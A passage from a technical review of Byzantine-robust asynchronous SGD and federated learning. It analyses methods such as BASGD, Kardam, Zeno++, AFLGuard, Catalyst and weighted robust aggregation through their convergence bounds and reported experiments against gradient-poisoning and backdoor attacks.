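More momentum reduces the first term, noise, but increases the second, staleness. Without momentum (μ = 0), the noise term stays at 2Kσ² however long training lasts, as in synchronous training when the server ignores past rounds.

Proposition 16 sets 1 − μ = √(ηL), which makes both terms proportional to η. A smaller learning rate over a longer training run then brings the whole error down to zero, at the order of

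√L / √T + √L · τ_max / √T

The delay term of plain asynchronous SGD, L · τ_max/T, falls faster than BASGDm's. But τ_max differs between the two methods, which makes the comparison less unfavourable to BASGDm. With 30 equally fast workers, τ_max would be 29 for plain asynchronous SGD and 3 for BASGDm with ten buffers. Yang and Li found almost no work on whether the dependence on τ_max in their bound is tight.

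One step of the proof appears to be wrong, however. It takes the variance of a worker's running average to be (1 − μ)²σ², which is the share of the newest gradient alone. The older gradients in the average are noisy as well, and together they raise the variance to

(1 − μ) · σ² / (1 + μ)

For μ = 0.9 this is 5.3% of σ² instead of 1%. With the larger value, the same argument still shows that the error vanishes, but even with the best η and μ, the bound shrinks only as (τ_max/T)^(2/5). Halving the bound then takes 5.7 times as many steps instead of four. A different proof may well restore the faster rate, since Karimireddy and colleagues obtained 1/√T for synchronous training with momentum.

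Momentum doesn't reduce the bias that arises when workers hold different kinds of data, because a worker's running average removes the noise in its gradients but keeps their systematic difference from the true gradient. Yang and Li leave open whether an asynchronous method can avoid a constant error in this case.

### Experiments with 30 workers

Yang and Li trained an image classifier, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 for 160 passes over the data, and a small language model on the text collection WikiText-2 for 40. They split the data at random among 30 workers, each with its own graphics processor, and slowed the workers down by random amounts. BASGD used ten buffers against three Byzantine workers and 15 against six in the image task. Besides training without attackers, they tested four attacks:

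- Random disturbance adds noise to every coordinate, with a standard deviation of one fifth of the gradient's length. In a model with 10,000 parameters, the noise would be about 20 times as long as the gradient.
- Negative gradient multiplies the worker's own gradient by −10.
- Fall of Empires sends −6 times the average of the honest gradients.
- A Little Is Enough shifts the honest average by a multiple of the standard deviation.

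For the last two, which were designed for synchronous rounds, the attackers used the last gradient that each honest worker had sent.

Without attackers, plain asynchronous SGD reached the best accuracy. BASGD was slightly less accurate, and its accuracy fell further as the number of buffers rose from 5 to 30. The loss is small given that, with ten buffers, the server takes at most a tenth as many steps from the same gradients. BASGDm also added little computing time. It took between 1,191 and 1,289 seconds depending on the aggregation rule, compared with 1,172 for plain asynchronous SGD and more than 1,520 for Kardam.

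The methods differed most under the negative-gradient attack. With three attackers and 27 honest workers, the average is (27 − 30)/30 = −0.1 times the honest gradient, so undefended training increases the loss. BASGD still trained fairly well, while Kardam failed to converge on the image task and diverged on the text task. Under random disturbance, Kardam converged but lost considerable accuracy.

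Yang and Li also counted the gradients that Kardam rejected under the negative-gradient attack with three Byzantine workers:

| Attackers assumed by Kardam | Honest gradients rejected | Byzantine gradients rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| 8 | 56.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 | 89.1% | 89.1% |

Kardam's filters did no better than chance. With 14 assumed attackers, the frequency filter alone discarded 85% of the gradients, because it then requires 29 of the 30 workers to take turns. But Damaskinos and colleagues had found that Kardam rejected every false gradient under the same attack with ten workers, so its success seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

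Momentum made the greatest difference against the two attacks that use the honest gradients. In the image task, BASGDm did considerably better than BASGD and Kardam, except against three workers using A Little Is Enough, where all methods performed about equally well. By Yang and Li's formula, these three attackers shifted the average by only 0.05 standard deviations, and six attackers shifted it by 0.21. Both shifts are far smaller than the 1.75 described earlier, so the results reveal little about how BASGDm would perform against a larger share of attackers. In the language task, BASGD with the trimmed mean did slightly worse than Kardam against these two attacks, but with momentum every rule they tried did better than Kardam.

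The experiments did not test flooding, so they do not show how well training works when an attacker's gradients crowd out those of the honest workers in its buffer. In the counts for Kardam, the three attackers sent 34,170 of the 341,700 gradients, or 11,390 each, the same number as each of the 27 honest workers. The experiments also did not cover workers with different kinds of data, for which the theory leaves a constant error.

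### Comparing only updates from the same model

BASGD still mixes gradients computed on different versions of the model, both within a buffer and across buffers. *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Catalyst, a method that avoids this mixing and, like BASGD, needs no data on the server. The workers, here called clients, send updated models instead of gradients, and the server records which version of the model each update started from.

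The server waits until 2f + 1 clients have sent updates computed on the latest model. It groups these updates by direction, keeps the largest group, shortens those longer than the median, and averages them. When a client's update arrives late, the server immediately sends that client the latest model and stores the update with others computed on the same old model. At the next step, it groups that whole set again and uses the late updates that pass, giving older ones less weight. It does this for the latest five model versions and accepts only one update per client and version, which also prevents flooding.

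An honest straggler therefore doesn't look like an outlier just because the model has moved on. However, fast clients have to wait for the next model after sending an update, so only the slow ones work without pauses. Cox and colleagues state that 2f + 1 clients are enough to tolerate f Byzantine ones. But if Byzantine clients can stay silent, more than 3f clients are needed, as with Kardam's frequency filter, and the paper's own comparison of methods gives this stricter limit for Catalyst.

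They compared Catalyst with BASGD, Kardam and FedAsync, an undefended asynchronous method that gives less weight to stale updates. Ten of 40 clients were Byzantine and multiplied their updates by −10. The table shows the accuracy in per cent after 750 seconds on MNIST and 7,000 seconds on CIFAR-10, with data that differed between clients:

| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
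|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAsync | 62.1 | 10.0 | 50.4 | 10.0 |
| Kardam | 92.0 | 36.0 | 64.8 | 10.1 |
| BASGD | 66.9 | 82.0 | 42.8 | 39.3 |
| Catalyst | 89.4 | 92.0 | 64.6 | 68.7 |

Catalyst performed best under attack on both datasets. Kardam was slightly ahead without attackers but broke down when attacked, and those runs ended before the time limit.

Oddly, BASGD was more accurate on MNIST with attackers than without, probably because of the number of buffers. Cox and colleagues set B to 2f + 1, which gives 21 buffers for ten attackers and one when there are none. With one buffer, BASGD is plain asynchronous SGD. The average delay would then be 39 steps without attackers and less than two with them. All methods shared one learning rate per dataset, and a rate that suits a delay of two can be far too high for a delay of 39. The comparison without attackers is therefore hardly a fair test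 of buffering.

Cox and colleagues also tested backdoor attacks on MNIST. In these attacks, Byzantine clients train the model to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. The attack succeeded on 98.5% of images with the pattern under FedAsync, 34.4% under BASGD, 12.7% under Kardam and 0.5% under Catalyst. Accuracy on normal images stayed above 93% with all four methods, so an operator who checked only that figure would not have noticed the attack.

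## Judging a single gradient against a stored reference

Buffers let the server compare gradients with each other again, but it has to wait for them to fill. Other methods still update the model asynchronously after each accepted gradient, and they check each new gradient against a stored reference. This reference provides the side information that a fixed function of a single gradient lacks. Kardam derives it from earlier gradients and models, while Zeno++ and the later AFLGuard derive it from the server's own data.

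### Kardam's Lipschitz filter

The server does not know the smoothness constant L, but it can observe how quickly gradients have changed so far. Kardam measures this with each worker's empirical Lipschitz coefficient, which is the change between the worker's last two gradients divided by the change between the models at which they were computed.

The server sorts the m coefficients and uses the (m − f)-th smallest as its threshold. With ten workers and f = 3, this is the seventh smallest. Whatever coefficients the three Byzantine workers have, the seventh smallest stays within the range of the honest workers' coefficients.

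For an arriving gradient g, the server computes a second ratio,

‖g − u‖ / ‖w^t − w^(t−1)‖

where u is the gradient it used for its last step. It accepts g if this ratio does not exceed the threshold.

In the earlier example with the loss w²/2, the server's fifteenth step used a gradient of 2.29 and moved the model from 2.29 to 2.06. Without noise, every honest coefficient is 1, so the threshold is 1.

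| Arriving gradient | Value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh and honest | 2.06 | 1.0 |
| Honest, 15 steps late | 10 | 33.7 |
| Byzantine | −1 | 14.4 |
| Byzantine copy of the last gradient | 2.29 | 0 |

The late worker computed its gradient on a model far from the current one, but the server divides by the length of a single step. This makes the honest late worker look more than twice as suspicious as the attacker. Damaskinos and colleagues make the general point in a conference poster, writing that "asynchrony can be viewed as Byzantine behavior".

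Noise makes this worse. The last step has length η‖u‖, so the ratio equals ‖g − u‖ / (η‖u‖). At the learning rate of 0.0015 that Damaskinos and colleagues used, two honest gradients whose difference is as long as u give a ratio of about 667. A worker's own coefficient is usually much lower, because the model takes many steps between that worker's two gradients. The rule as published would therefore probably reject most honest gradients.

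*AFLGuard* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a different test, in which the server compares the worker's coefficient with the median of all coefficients. With such a test, lateness matters only when the curvature of the loss varies. Suppose the curvature is 1 near the start of training and 0.1 later. A slow worker whose last two models both come from the start has a coefficient of 1, the others have 0.1, and the server rejects the slow worker. This matches how Damaskinos and colleagues describe the honest workers their filter rejects, so their program may have worked this way.

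### The useful share of gradients and the damping of stale ones

Damaskinos and colleagues derive bounds on the share of useful gradients, which they call the slowdown although a higher value is better:

(m − 2f) / (m − f) ≤ useful share ≤ (m − f) / m

The upper bound describes training without attackers. The filter still rejects gradients from f workers, so with m = 10 and f = 3 it accepts gradients from seven of ten, or 70%. The lower bound describes the most wasteful attack, in which three Byzantine workers send gradients that hardly change and so get the three lowest coefficients. The filter accepts the seven lowest coefficients, which now include only four from honest workers, and rejects the other three honest workers. Four of the seven accepted gradients are therefore honest, and the bound is 4/7, or 57%.

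The two bounds have different denominators. Damaskinos and colleagues define the useful share as a fraction of all gradients delivered, so the attack leaves four of ten, or 40%. The 57% figure is the share of accepted gradients that are honest.

After filtering, Kardam multiplies each accepted gradient by a damping factor Λ(τ), which is 1 for a fresh gradient and falls as the delay grows:

w^(t+1) = w^t − η_t · Λ(τ) · g

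DynSGD, an existing method, scales a gradient with delay τ by 1/(1 + τ). Kardam also allows exponential functions such as e^(−0.2τ). At a delay of 5, the exponential factor is 0.37 and the DynSGD factor is 0.17. At a delay of 40, the exponential factor is 0.0003 and the DynSGD factor is 0.024. The exponential function therefore keeps more of the moderately late gradients and almost none of the very late ones.

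The learning rate in Kardam's convergence theorem is divided by the average damping factor of the gradients in the current step. If the server uses one gradient per step, this average is that gradient's own damping factor, Λ(τ), so the damping cancels out. The theorem's version of Kardam therefore damps stale gradients only relative to others in the same step, so the damping has an effect only if the server collects several gradients per step.

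### Kardam on CIFAR-100 and EMNIST

The main experiments tested damping more than defence. Damaskinos and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, with ten honest workers and the filter set to tolerate three attackers. They drew delays from a normal distribution with a mean of 12 steps and a standard deviation of 4. Without damping, training diverged. The function e^(−0.2τ) converged faster than DynSGD's, while e^(−0.5τ) was slower because it gave many gradients almost no weight. With a second distribution of much longer delays, DynSGD's function did better than e^(−0.2τ). They report similar results in the supplement on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. The choice of damping function therefore depends on the delays an engineer expects, although the method does not need a maximum delay.

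The filter discarded 27.9% of gradients with DynSGD's function and 19.6% with the exponential one. Both shares are below the 30% that the upper bound implies, so more gradients passed than the theorem allows. The proof's assumption that the filter accepts a fixed share of workers therefore does not hold in practice.

The main paper includes only the attack described earlier, in which three workers multiplied their gradients by −10. Damaskinos and colleagues argue that nobody can test every possible attack, so resilience has to be proved and experiments should measure how much the defense degrades training. That is reasonable, but a filter can reject every false gradient by rejecting nearly all gradients, and a count of rejected Byzantine gradients alone would not reveal this.

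### Zeno++ and the validation gradient

In *Zeno++*, Xie and colleagues replace the history with a small validation set on the server. The idea is to try out each gradient and see whether the loss falls. Let f_s be the loss on a random sample from the validation set. The score of a gradient g at the current model w is

f_s(w) − f_s(w − ηg) − p · ‖g‖²

The first two terms measure how much the step would lower the loss. The last term, with a small weight p, penalises long steps.

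This score requires the server to compute the loss on its sample again for every arrival. Xie and colleagues therefore replace the drop in loss by its first-order approximation, η⟨v, g⟩, where v is the gradient of f_s and ⟨v, g⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors. They also let the server reuse v for up to k steps. When a gradient arrives, the server does the following:

1. Rescale g to the length of v.
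2. Compute η⟨v, g⟩ − p‖g‖².
3. Apply the rescaled gradient if the result is at least −ηε, where ε is a small tolerance. Otherwise, discard it.

In the running example, v is 2.06. The server scales the straggler's gradient of 10 down to 2.06 to match v, then accepts it. It rejects the attacker's −1 because that gradient points the opposite way. A Byzantine gradient of 60, which earlier moved the model from 2.06 to −3.94, now moves it only to 1.85.

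Since g and v have the same length after rescaling, the rule depends only on the angle between them and on ‖v‖. The server accepts g if

cosine of the angle ≥ p/η − ε/‖v‖²

Xie and colleagues used η = 0.1, p = 0.002 and ε = 0.1. If ‖v‖ is 1, the right-hand side is −0.08, so the server accepts gradients at angles up to about 95 degrees from v. Once ‖v‖ falls below about 0.31, the right-hand side is below −1 and every direction passes, including the opposite of v. The rescaling still keeps such steps short, and Xie and colleagues found that results hardly depended on ε. But with these settings, the test rejects nothing late in training if the validation gradient becomes that small.

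The server judges each gradient individually and never counts workers, so the method needs neither an honest majority nor reliable identities. In the experiments, ten workers trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, and the server kept 2,500 of the 50,000 training images for validation. Each gradient arrived with a random delay of up to 5, 10 or 15 steps, depending on the experiment. The server refreshed the stored reference v every ten steps using 128 images, an average of 12.8 images per step, while each worker's gradient used 128.

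Without attackers, Zeno++ learned slightly more slowly than undefended asynchronous SGD and faster than Kardam. When four of the ten workers multiplied their gradients by −10, Zeno++ was only slightly slower than undefended training without an attack. With eight attackers, it slowed further but made reasonable progress, while both undefended training and Kardam failed. Training on the server's 2,500 validation images alone did worse than Zeno++, so the workers' gradients improved the result.

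Kardam again rejected all the Byzantine gradients in these tests, but it also rejected nearly 99% of the correct ones. It did worse than the server did by training alone on its validation images, and Xie and colleagues conclude that distributed training with Kardam is pointless in that case. The comparison is harsh, since four of the ten workers were attackers, more than the one third that Kardam is designed to tolerate, and its frequency filter rejects additional gradients. Zeno++ also discarded correct gradients, about half of them.

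### What "arbitrarily stale" covers

In the abstract of *Zeno++*, Xie and colleagues claim that the method tolerates "arbitrarily stale worker updates", and in another version of the paper they refer to "full asynchrony with unbounded delay". Their theorems limit only the age of the validation gradient v, which can be at most k steps old.

The proof can ignore the workers' delays because it never assumes that an accepted gradient came from an honest worker. It needs only that the gradient has passed the test against v and has the same length as v, both of which the server enforces. Fixing the length also limits how far the model can move while v ages. If no validation gradient is longer than G, k steps move the model by at most k · η · G, even if every accepted gradient is Byzantine. In the drift bound for workers' gradients, by contrast, a Byzantine vector could have any length.

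However, the theorem guarantees safety but not that late workers will be useful. The number of steps T counts only accepted gradients. If the descent direction has changed since a worker received the model, the server discards that worker's gradient and T does not increase. If all honest gradients arrive too late to pass, training could stall forever without contradicting the theorem.

The stated convergence rate also appears to be empty. The theorem requires p ≥ α√η for a constant α, and with η = 1/(LT) Xie and colleagues obtain an error of order 1/(α√T). But after rescaling, ⟨v, g⟩ cannot exceed ‖v‖², so a gradient can pass only if

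p ≤ η · (1 + ε/‖v‖²)

Together the two conditions give α ≤ √η · (1 + ε/‖v‖²). The theorem assumes that ‖v‖ never falls below a fixed positive value, so α must shrink at least as fast as 1/√T, which keeps 1/(α√T) from shrinking. If α stays constant, the server accepts no gradients once T is large enough. This does not affect the experiments, but the proof does not show that the error vanishes.

### AFLGuard and the distance from the server's gradient

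Fang and colleagues object that an honest gradient may not point in the same general direction as the server's when both are stale or when the server's data differ from the workers'. AFLGuard therefore tests the distance between the two. With v as the server's gradient, it accepts g if

‖g − v‖ ≤ λ · ‖v‖

and applies it without rescaling. Kardam's published rule has the same form, with the last applied gradient u in place of v and η times the threshold in place of λ. The difference is that u may have come from an attacker.

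When λ is below 1, every accepted gradient points less than 90 degrees away from v, but when λ is above 1, the test also accepts the zero vector and some vectors more than 90 degrees away from v. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 or 1.8, depending on the dataset. At 1.8, an attacker can send −0.8v and pass. If the honest gradients equal v and 20% of the workers send −0.8v, training runs at 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64 of its normal speed. It stops if the attackers' share rises to about 56%.

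The guarantee nevertheless claims to hold for any number of malicious workers. It bounds the distance to the best model w*:

‖w^t − w*‖ ≤ (1 − q)^t · ‖w^0 − w*‖ + 4ηΓ(λ + 1)/q

Here Γ falls in proportion to 1/√N as the number N of trusted examples grows. The theorem assumes strong convexity, the same distribution for all data, and a server gradient with no delay. It sets no limit on the workers' delays, for the same reason as in Zeno++.

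The bound is useful only if q is positive, which requires λ < 2μ/(μ + L), where μ measures the strong convexity. Since μ ≤ L, λ must be below 1. If λ were 1 or more and every worker were an attacker, they could all send zero vectors forever without being rejected. For the paper's linear regression model and learning rate of 1/1600, λ would have to be below about 0.5, but the experiment meant to support the theorem used 1.5. The count t must also leave out rejected gradients. Otherwise the bound would imply that the model approaches w* even when the server rejects every gradient and the model never moves.

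The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. Fang and colleagues gave the server 100 trusted examples, half of them from a single class, and made 20% of the workers malicious. The table shows test error rates on CIFAR-10 with 40 workers. The adaptive attack was designed specifically to defeat AFLGuard.

| Method | No attack | Gradient times −10 | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
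| Kardam | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| BASGD | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Zeno++ | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| AFLGuard | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

On MNIST, where guessing among the ten classes gives an error of 0.90, AFLGuard's error stayed at 0.07 under every attack. Training on the 100 trusted examples alone gave 0.21. AFLGuard's error barely changed when the workers' maximum delay rose from 5 to 50 steps, or when the server refreshed its gradient only every 200 steps. Zeno++ withstood the adaptive attack only up to a server delay of 80 steps.

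### Is a small trusted dataset a reasonable demand?

Critics of server data raise concerns about cost, privacy and mismatch. On cost, Fang and colleagues think a service provider can afford a small clean dataset, and they suggest that Google could collect text from its employees for Gboard, its phone keyboard. Since 100 examples were enough in the tests by Fang and colleagues, cost is a weak objection for most tasks, although tuning λ took another 200 clean examples, which followed the distribution of the workers' data.

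Cox and colleagues call the server dataset a strong assumption and a privacy problem, as Yang and Li did earlier in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*. Using text that employees volunteer avoids the privacy problem, but employees may not write like the public. Xie and colleagues suggest getting the data from a trusted third party or from trusted workers who upload examples with added noise. Workers' own data would be more representative, but federated learning is supposed to make collecting them unnecessary.

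How much a mismatch matters depends on the test. Fang and colleagues varied the share of trusted MNIST examples that show one particular digit, from 10%, which is an even mix, to 100%. Without any attack, the error rates were:

| Share of one digit | Zeno++ | AFLGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0.88 | 0.11 |

Surprisingly, AFLGuard still works when the server's data includes only one digit, probably because λ is large. At λ = 1.5, the server accepts every gradient up to half the length of v, whatever its direction, so the test mainly limits length. This lets AFLGuard accept unusual honest gradients, but also short malicious ones.

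Newer tests are less favourable to Zeno++ and AFLGuard. Gao and colleagues gave both methods 100 examples drawn evenly from the workers' own data, a better match than in the experiments by Fang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious workers, a backdoor attack with enlarged gradients still succeeded on 54% of the targeted images under Zeno++ and 26% under AFLGuard, compared with the 6% and 1% that Fang and colleagues had measured for an attack of the same type. Gao and colleagues also found that both methods got worse with longer worker delays, and that their errors rose sharply when the workers' data differed strongly. With such data, a trusted set can match the combined data perfectly and still not resemble any individual worker's data.

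The two papers' experiments used different learning rates and numbers of workers, so neither result refutes the other. On present evidence, a small trusted set is a sound choice when the workers hold similar data and someone can collect examples openly, but a poor one when the workers' data differ widely, as they often do in federated learning.

### Newer methods without server data

SecureAFL, the method of Gao and colleagues, combines a test like Kardam's with estimates of the absent workers' gradients. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the test alone gave little protection against an adaptive attack. The model's error rate was 0.90 with only the test, compared with 0.18 with the full method.

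The estimates are fairly rough, with an average error of 81% of the true gradient's length early in training and 59% at the end, so the median has to compensate for a lot of error. The convergence proof again assumes an honest majority and a maximum delay τ_max for every worker, and its error bound contains a term proportional to τ_max². Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method also raises a privacy concern of its own, because a server that predicts a worker's gradients learns more about that worker.

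In *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting*, Shen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that differences in data and devices undermine both of the usual tests, similarity between models and consistency over time. Their alternative, Belisa, uses what they call feature fingerprints.

In *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates*, Paul, Roy and colleagues (2026) avoid accepting or rejecting gradients. In the simplest form of their method, FAR-SIGN, the server stores a running average of each worker's gradients. When a worker reports, the server moves every parameter by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of that worker's stored average, and then adds the new gradient to the average. Because only the sign matters, a Byzantine worker with a stored average of −20 moves a parameter no further than one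 with −1. If all workers report equally often and fewer than half are Byzantine, the honest workers' signs outweigh the Byzantine ones.

The average is necessary because the sign of a noisy gradient can differ from the sign of its mean. If an honest gradient is −1 in four cases out of five and 9 in the fifth, its mean is 1, but it is usually negative. The server therefore shrinks the step size faster than the weight of new gradients in the averages, so that the averages can keep up with changes in the model.

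Paul and colleagues tested FAR-SIGN on MNIST with 24% Byzantine workers and nearly identical data on all workers. FAR-SIGN reached 80% accuracy in 11 to 37 seconds, depending on the attack, while the fastest method with robust aggregation took 223 to 420 seconds. Its final accuracy was 89.6% without an attack and 89.0% when attackers sent constant values. These accuracies are modest for MNIST, and the tests do not cover workers with different data.

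The basic analysis also assumes that every worker is equally likely to report next, which excludes flooding. For unequal workers, Paul and colleagues propose dividing each worker's steps by its probability of reporting. The server would then have to know or estimate these probabilities, and an attacker can change its own. Their analysis requires every delay in a run to be at most τ, a random number with a finite mean square. Delays are therefore bounded within each run, but the bound can differ between runs, with no fixed limit, and the server need not know it.

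## Counting Byzantine updates instead of Byzantine workers

FAR-SIGN can rely on its honest majority only if all workers report equally often, and most of the other guarantees are also based on the number of Byzantine workers. *Weight for Robustness*, by Tehila Dahan and Kfir Levy (NeurIPS 2024), bases its guarantees on the number of Byzantine updates instead. Its server takes a step whenever an update arrives and needs no data of its own.

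### The share of updates

Let t_B be the number of updates among the first t that came from Byzantine workers. Dahan and Levy assume that there is a constant λ below one half with

t_B ≤ λ · t at every step t

The sender decides whether an update is Byzantine, so a correct vector from a Byzantine worker also counts towards λ.

If two of nine workers (22%) are Byzantine and each is four times as fast as an honest worker, they send 8 of every 15 updates (53%). If five of the nine are Byzantine but work at half an honest worker's speed, they send 38% of the updates, and the assumption holds even though most workers are Byzantine.

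When all workers are equally fast, the share of updates equals the share of workers. After R rounds the server has received m · R updates, f · R of them from Byzantine workers, so λ = f/m, which is δ in synchronous training. This is exact only at the end of a round, since a Byzantine worker that reports first has sent 100% of the updates so far. The assumption, read literally, requires the first two updates to be honest, because one Byzantine update out of two is already half. It has to be this strict because the server combines the updates it holds at every step.

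### A delay limit relative to each worker

The second assumption compares each worker's delay with that worker's own record. If a_k is the smallest delay that worker k ever has, all its delays τ must satisfy

a_k ≤ τ ≤ K · a_k

with the same constant K for every worker. (Dahan and Levy count a gradient on the current model as having a delay of 1. With a smallest delay of 0, the condition would force all delays to be 0.)

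| Range of a worker's delays | Fixed maximum of 50 | Relative limit K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | always too late | allowed |
| 30 to 60 | sometimes too late | allowed |
| 1 to 10 | allowed | not allowed |

Neither kind of limit is weaker than the other in general. The relative limit suits a consistently slow worker, but it is a problem for a fast worker that occasionally pauses, because a single quick response permanently lowers a_k.

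Randomness alone can make K large. Suppose each update comes from a given worker with probability 1/20, independently of earlier updates. Over 10,000 steps, this worker reports about 500 times. About 25 of those reports come directly after its own previous one, so its smallest delay is 1. Its longest delay will be around 130, and K must be at least that large.

### Weighted medians and weighted trimming

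The server gives each worker's vector x_k a weight s_k, the number of updates that the worker has sent so far. Honest workers must hold at least a share 1 − λ of the total weight. Let x̄ be the weighted average of the honest vectors, and let ρ² be the weighted average of their expected squared distances from x̄. A rule with output x̂ is (c_λ, λ)-weighted robust if

E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ c_λ · ρ²

The Byzantine share, which was a separate factor in the earlier condition, is now part of c_λ, which should shrink in proportion to λ.

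The published definition does not square the norm on the left, which must be a misprint. If every vector shrank to a tenth of its length, the unsquared left side would fall to a tenth and the right side to a hundredth, so no fixed constant could work at every scale. The proofs in the paper's appendix also bound the squared distance, and *Fault Tolerant ML* (Dahan and Levy, 2024) squares the norm in the unweighted version of the definition.

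The weighted geometric median is the point y with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the vectors,

s_1 · ‖y − x_1‖ + … + s_m · ‖y − x_m‖

To compute the weighted coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the values in each coordinate and adds up their weights, starting from the smallest value. The result is the value at which the sum first exceeds half of the total weight. If the sum equals half at some value, the server averages that value and the next.

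The third rule is a trimming step that improves on either median:

1. Compute a weighted median x_0.
2. Sort the vectors by their distance from x_0.
3. Keep the closest ones until they hold a share 1 − λ of the weight, counting the last one only in part if necessary.
4. Return the weighted average of what is left.

Suppose five workers have sent 15 updates, and three of the five are Byzantine but slow:

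| Worker | Updates | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 7 | 0.9 |
| B, honest | 4 | 1.1 |
| C, Byzantine | 1 | −20 |
| D, Byzantine | 1 | −20 |
| E, Byzantine | 2 | −20 |

The ordinary median is −20. In the weighted median, the three Byzantine values have a total weight of 4, and worker A brings the sum to 11, which exceeds half the total weight (7.5), so the result is 0.9. With λ set to 1/3, the trimming step keeps all of A's weight of 7 and 3 of B's 4, for a total of 10. The resulting average is 0.96, compared with an honest average of 0.97. The weighted medians do not use λ, but the server has to know or guess it for trimming.

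Both weighted medians have the proven constant

c_λ = (1 + λ/(1 − 2λ))²

At λ = 1/3 the fraction is 1 and the constant is 4. *Weight for Robustness* gives two different values for the constant of the trimming step. Its summary table gives λ times the median's constant, or 4/3, but the lemma it proves gives 60λ(1 + c_λ), or 100.

| λ | Weighted median | Trimming, summary table | Trimming, proven |
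|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.13 | 13.6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 1.33 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 3.6 | 240 |

The table evidently leaves out constant factors and shows only how the bound depends on λ. With the factors included, trimming has a better guarantee than the median alone only when λ is below about 0.8%. The factor of 60 comes from a series of loose estimates, so trimming is probably much better than its guarantee. The lower limit for rules without weights, f/(m − 2f), is 1 when a third of the vectors are Byzantine, so the median's value of 4 is fairly good there.

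### One stored vector per worker

SecureAFL estimates what the absent workers would have sent. Dahan and Levy's server instead uses the last vector that each of them did send. When worker k reports at step t, the server does the following:

1. Replace the stored vector of worker k, and add 1 to s_k.
2. Combine all m stored vectors with a weighted robust rule.
3. Move w by the result times −η · t, and if this takes w out of an allowed region of diameter D, return it to the nearest point in the region.
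4. Form x, the average of all the w's so far, in which the w of step t has weight t.
5. Send x to worker k.

A worker that has not yet reported has weight 0. Only one worker has reported at the first step, so the combination contains a single vector, and that first update must be honest.

The method, called asynchronous robust μ²-SGD, needs more memory and computation than plain asynchronous SGD. The server stores m vectors of d numbers each and combines all of them whenever an update arrives. A synchronous server combines them once for every m gradients, so with 25 workers, the asynchronous server runs the robust rule 25 times as often for the same number of gradients.

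### Why old vectors stay usable

A stored vector may be hundreds of steps old when the server uses it again. To handle this, the method uses double momentum, which combines two existing forms of averaging. Dahan and Levy (2023) developed double momentum in *Do Stochastic, Feel Noiseless* to make ordinary SGD less sensitive to the learning rate.

The first is the average x, at which the workers compute their gradients. The newest w has a weight of only 2/(t + 1) in it, so x moves more and more slowly. During a delay of τ steps it moves by at most

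4 · D · τ / t

A delay of 100 can therefore shift x by up to 40% of D at step 1,000, but by at most 4% at step 10,000. The earlier drift bound required a limit G on the length of every vector the server applied. This bound holds without that limit, because even an enormous Byzantine vector cannot move w out of the allowed region.

The second form of averaging takes place at the workers. Unlike with ordinary momentum, the worker moves its average to the new model before adding to it. On its s-th report it draws one example z, computes the gradient on z at both its old and its new query point, and sends

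v_new = ∇f(x_new; z) + (1 − 1/s) · (v_old − ∇f(x_old; z))

For the loss w²/2 again, the gradient at x is x + n, where the noise n depends only on the example. The same n appears in both gradients, so most of it cancels. v_new is then exactly the correct value x_new plus the average of the noise from all s reports. This average has variance σ²/s, however far x has moved in the meantime. The method requires computing a second gradient for every example.

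The cancellation is incomplete when the curvature of the loss differs between examples. If σ_L measures this difference, the expected squared error of an honest worker's vector is at most σ̃²/s, with

σ̃² = 2σ² + 32 · D² · K² · σ_L²

This step uses the relative delay limit. A worker with a steady delay of 100 has reported 100 times by step 10,000, and x moves by at most 4% of D between two of its reports, which is 4D/s for s = 100. A worker with a steady delay of 10 has reported 1,000 times, and x moves by at most 0.4% of D, which is 4D/s for s = 1,000. Slow workers make fewer but larger corrections, so only the variation in a worker's delay matters.

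The weights follow from the same bound. Suppose one honest worker has sent 99 updates and another only one. If their errors are independent, the plain average of their two vectors has a squared error of about 0.25σ̃². The weighted average has a squared error of 0.01σ̃², as if a single worker had sent all 100 updates. The stored vectors were computed at older query points, which biases the combined vector, but this bias is at most of order L · D · τ/t and also fades during training.

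### How fast the error falls

After T steps, the expected gap between the loss at x and the lowest possible loss is at most of order

D · σ̃ · √(1 + c_λ · m) / √T + (G* · D + L · D² · τ̄ · √(1 + c_λ)) / T

G* is the length of the gradient at the best point, which is zero if that point lies inside the allowed region. τ̄ is the longest current delay of any worker, averaged over all steps. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the first term and quarters the second, so in a long run the delays in τ̄ have little effect on the bound. If every worker reports in turn, the bound matches the one Dahan and Levy had proved for synchronous training, which is why they call the asynchronous bound optimal.

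But K is part of σ̃, so it affects the first term, which decays more slowly. For a worker whose smallest delay is 1, K is at least as large as the worker's longest delay. If this delay determines K and the curvature differs enough between examples, the first term grows like τ_max/√T, the same order that Yang and Li obtained for BASGDm. The independence from delays therefore holds when each worker's delays are steady, but is mostly lost when they vary widely.

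Byzantine updates affect the bound through c_λ. With 25 workers, the weighted median and λ = 1/3, the factor √(1 + c_λ · m) is about 10, so the first term takes about 100 times as many steps to shrink to the same size as with a factor of 1. Even with λ = 0, the median has c_λ = 1, which gives a factor of 5.1. Only the trimming step reaches a factor of 1 at λ = 0, because it removes nothing and returns the weighted average.

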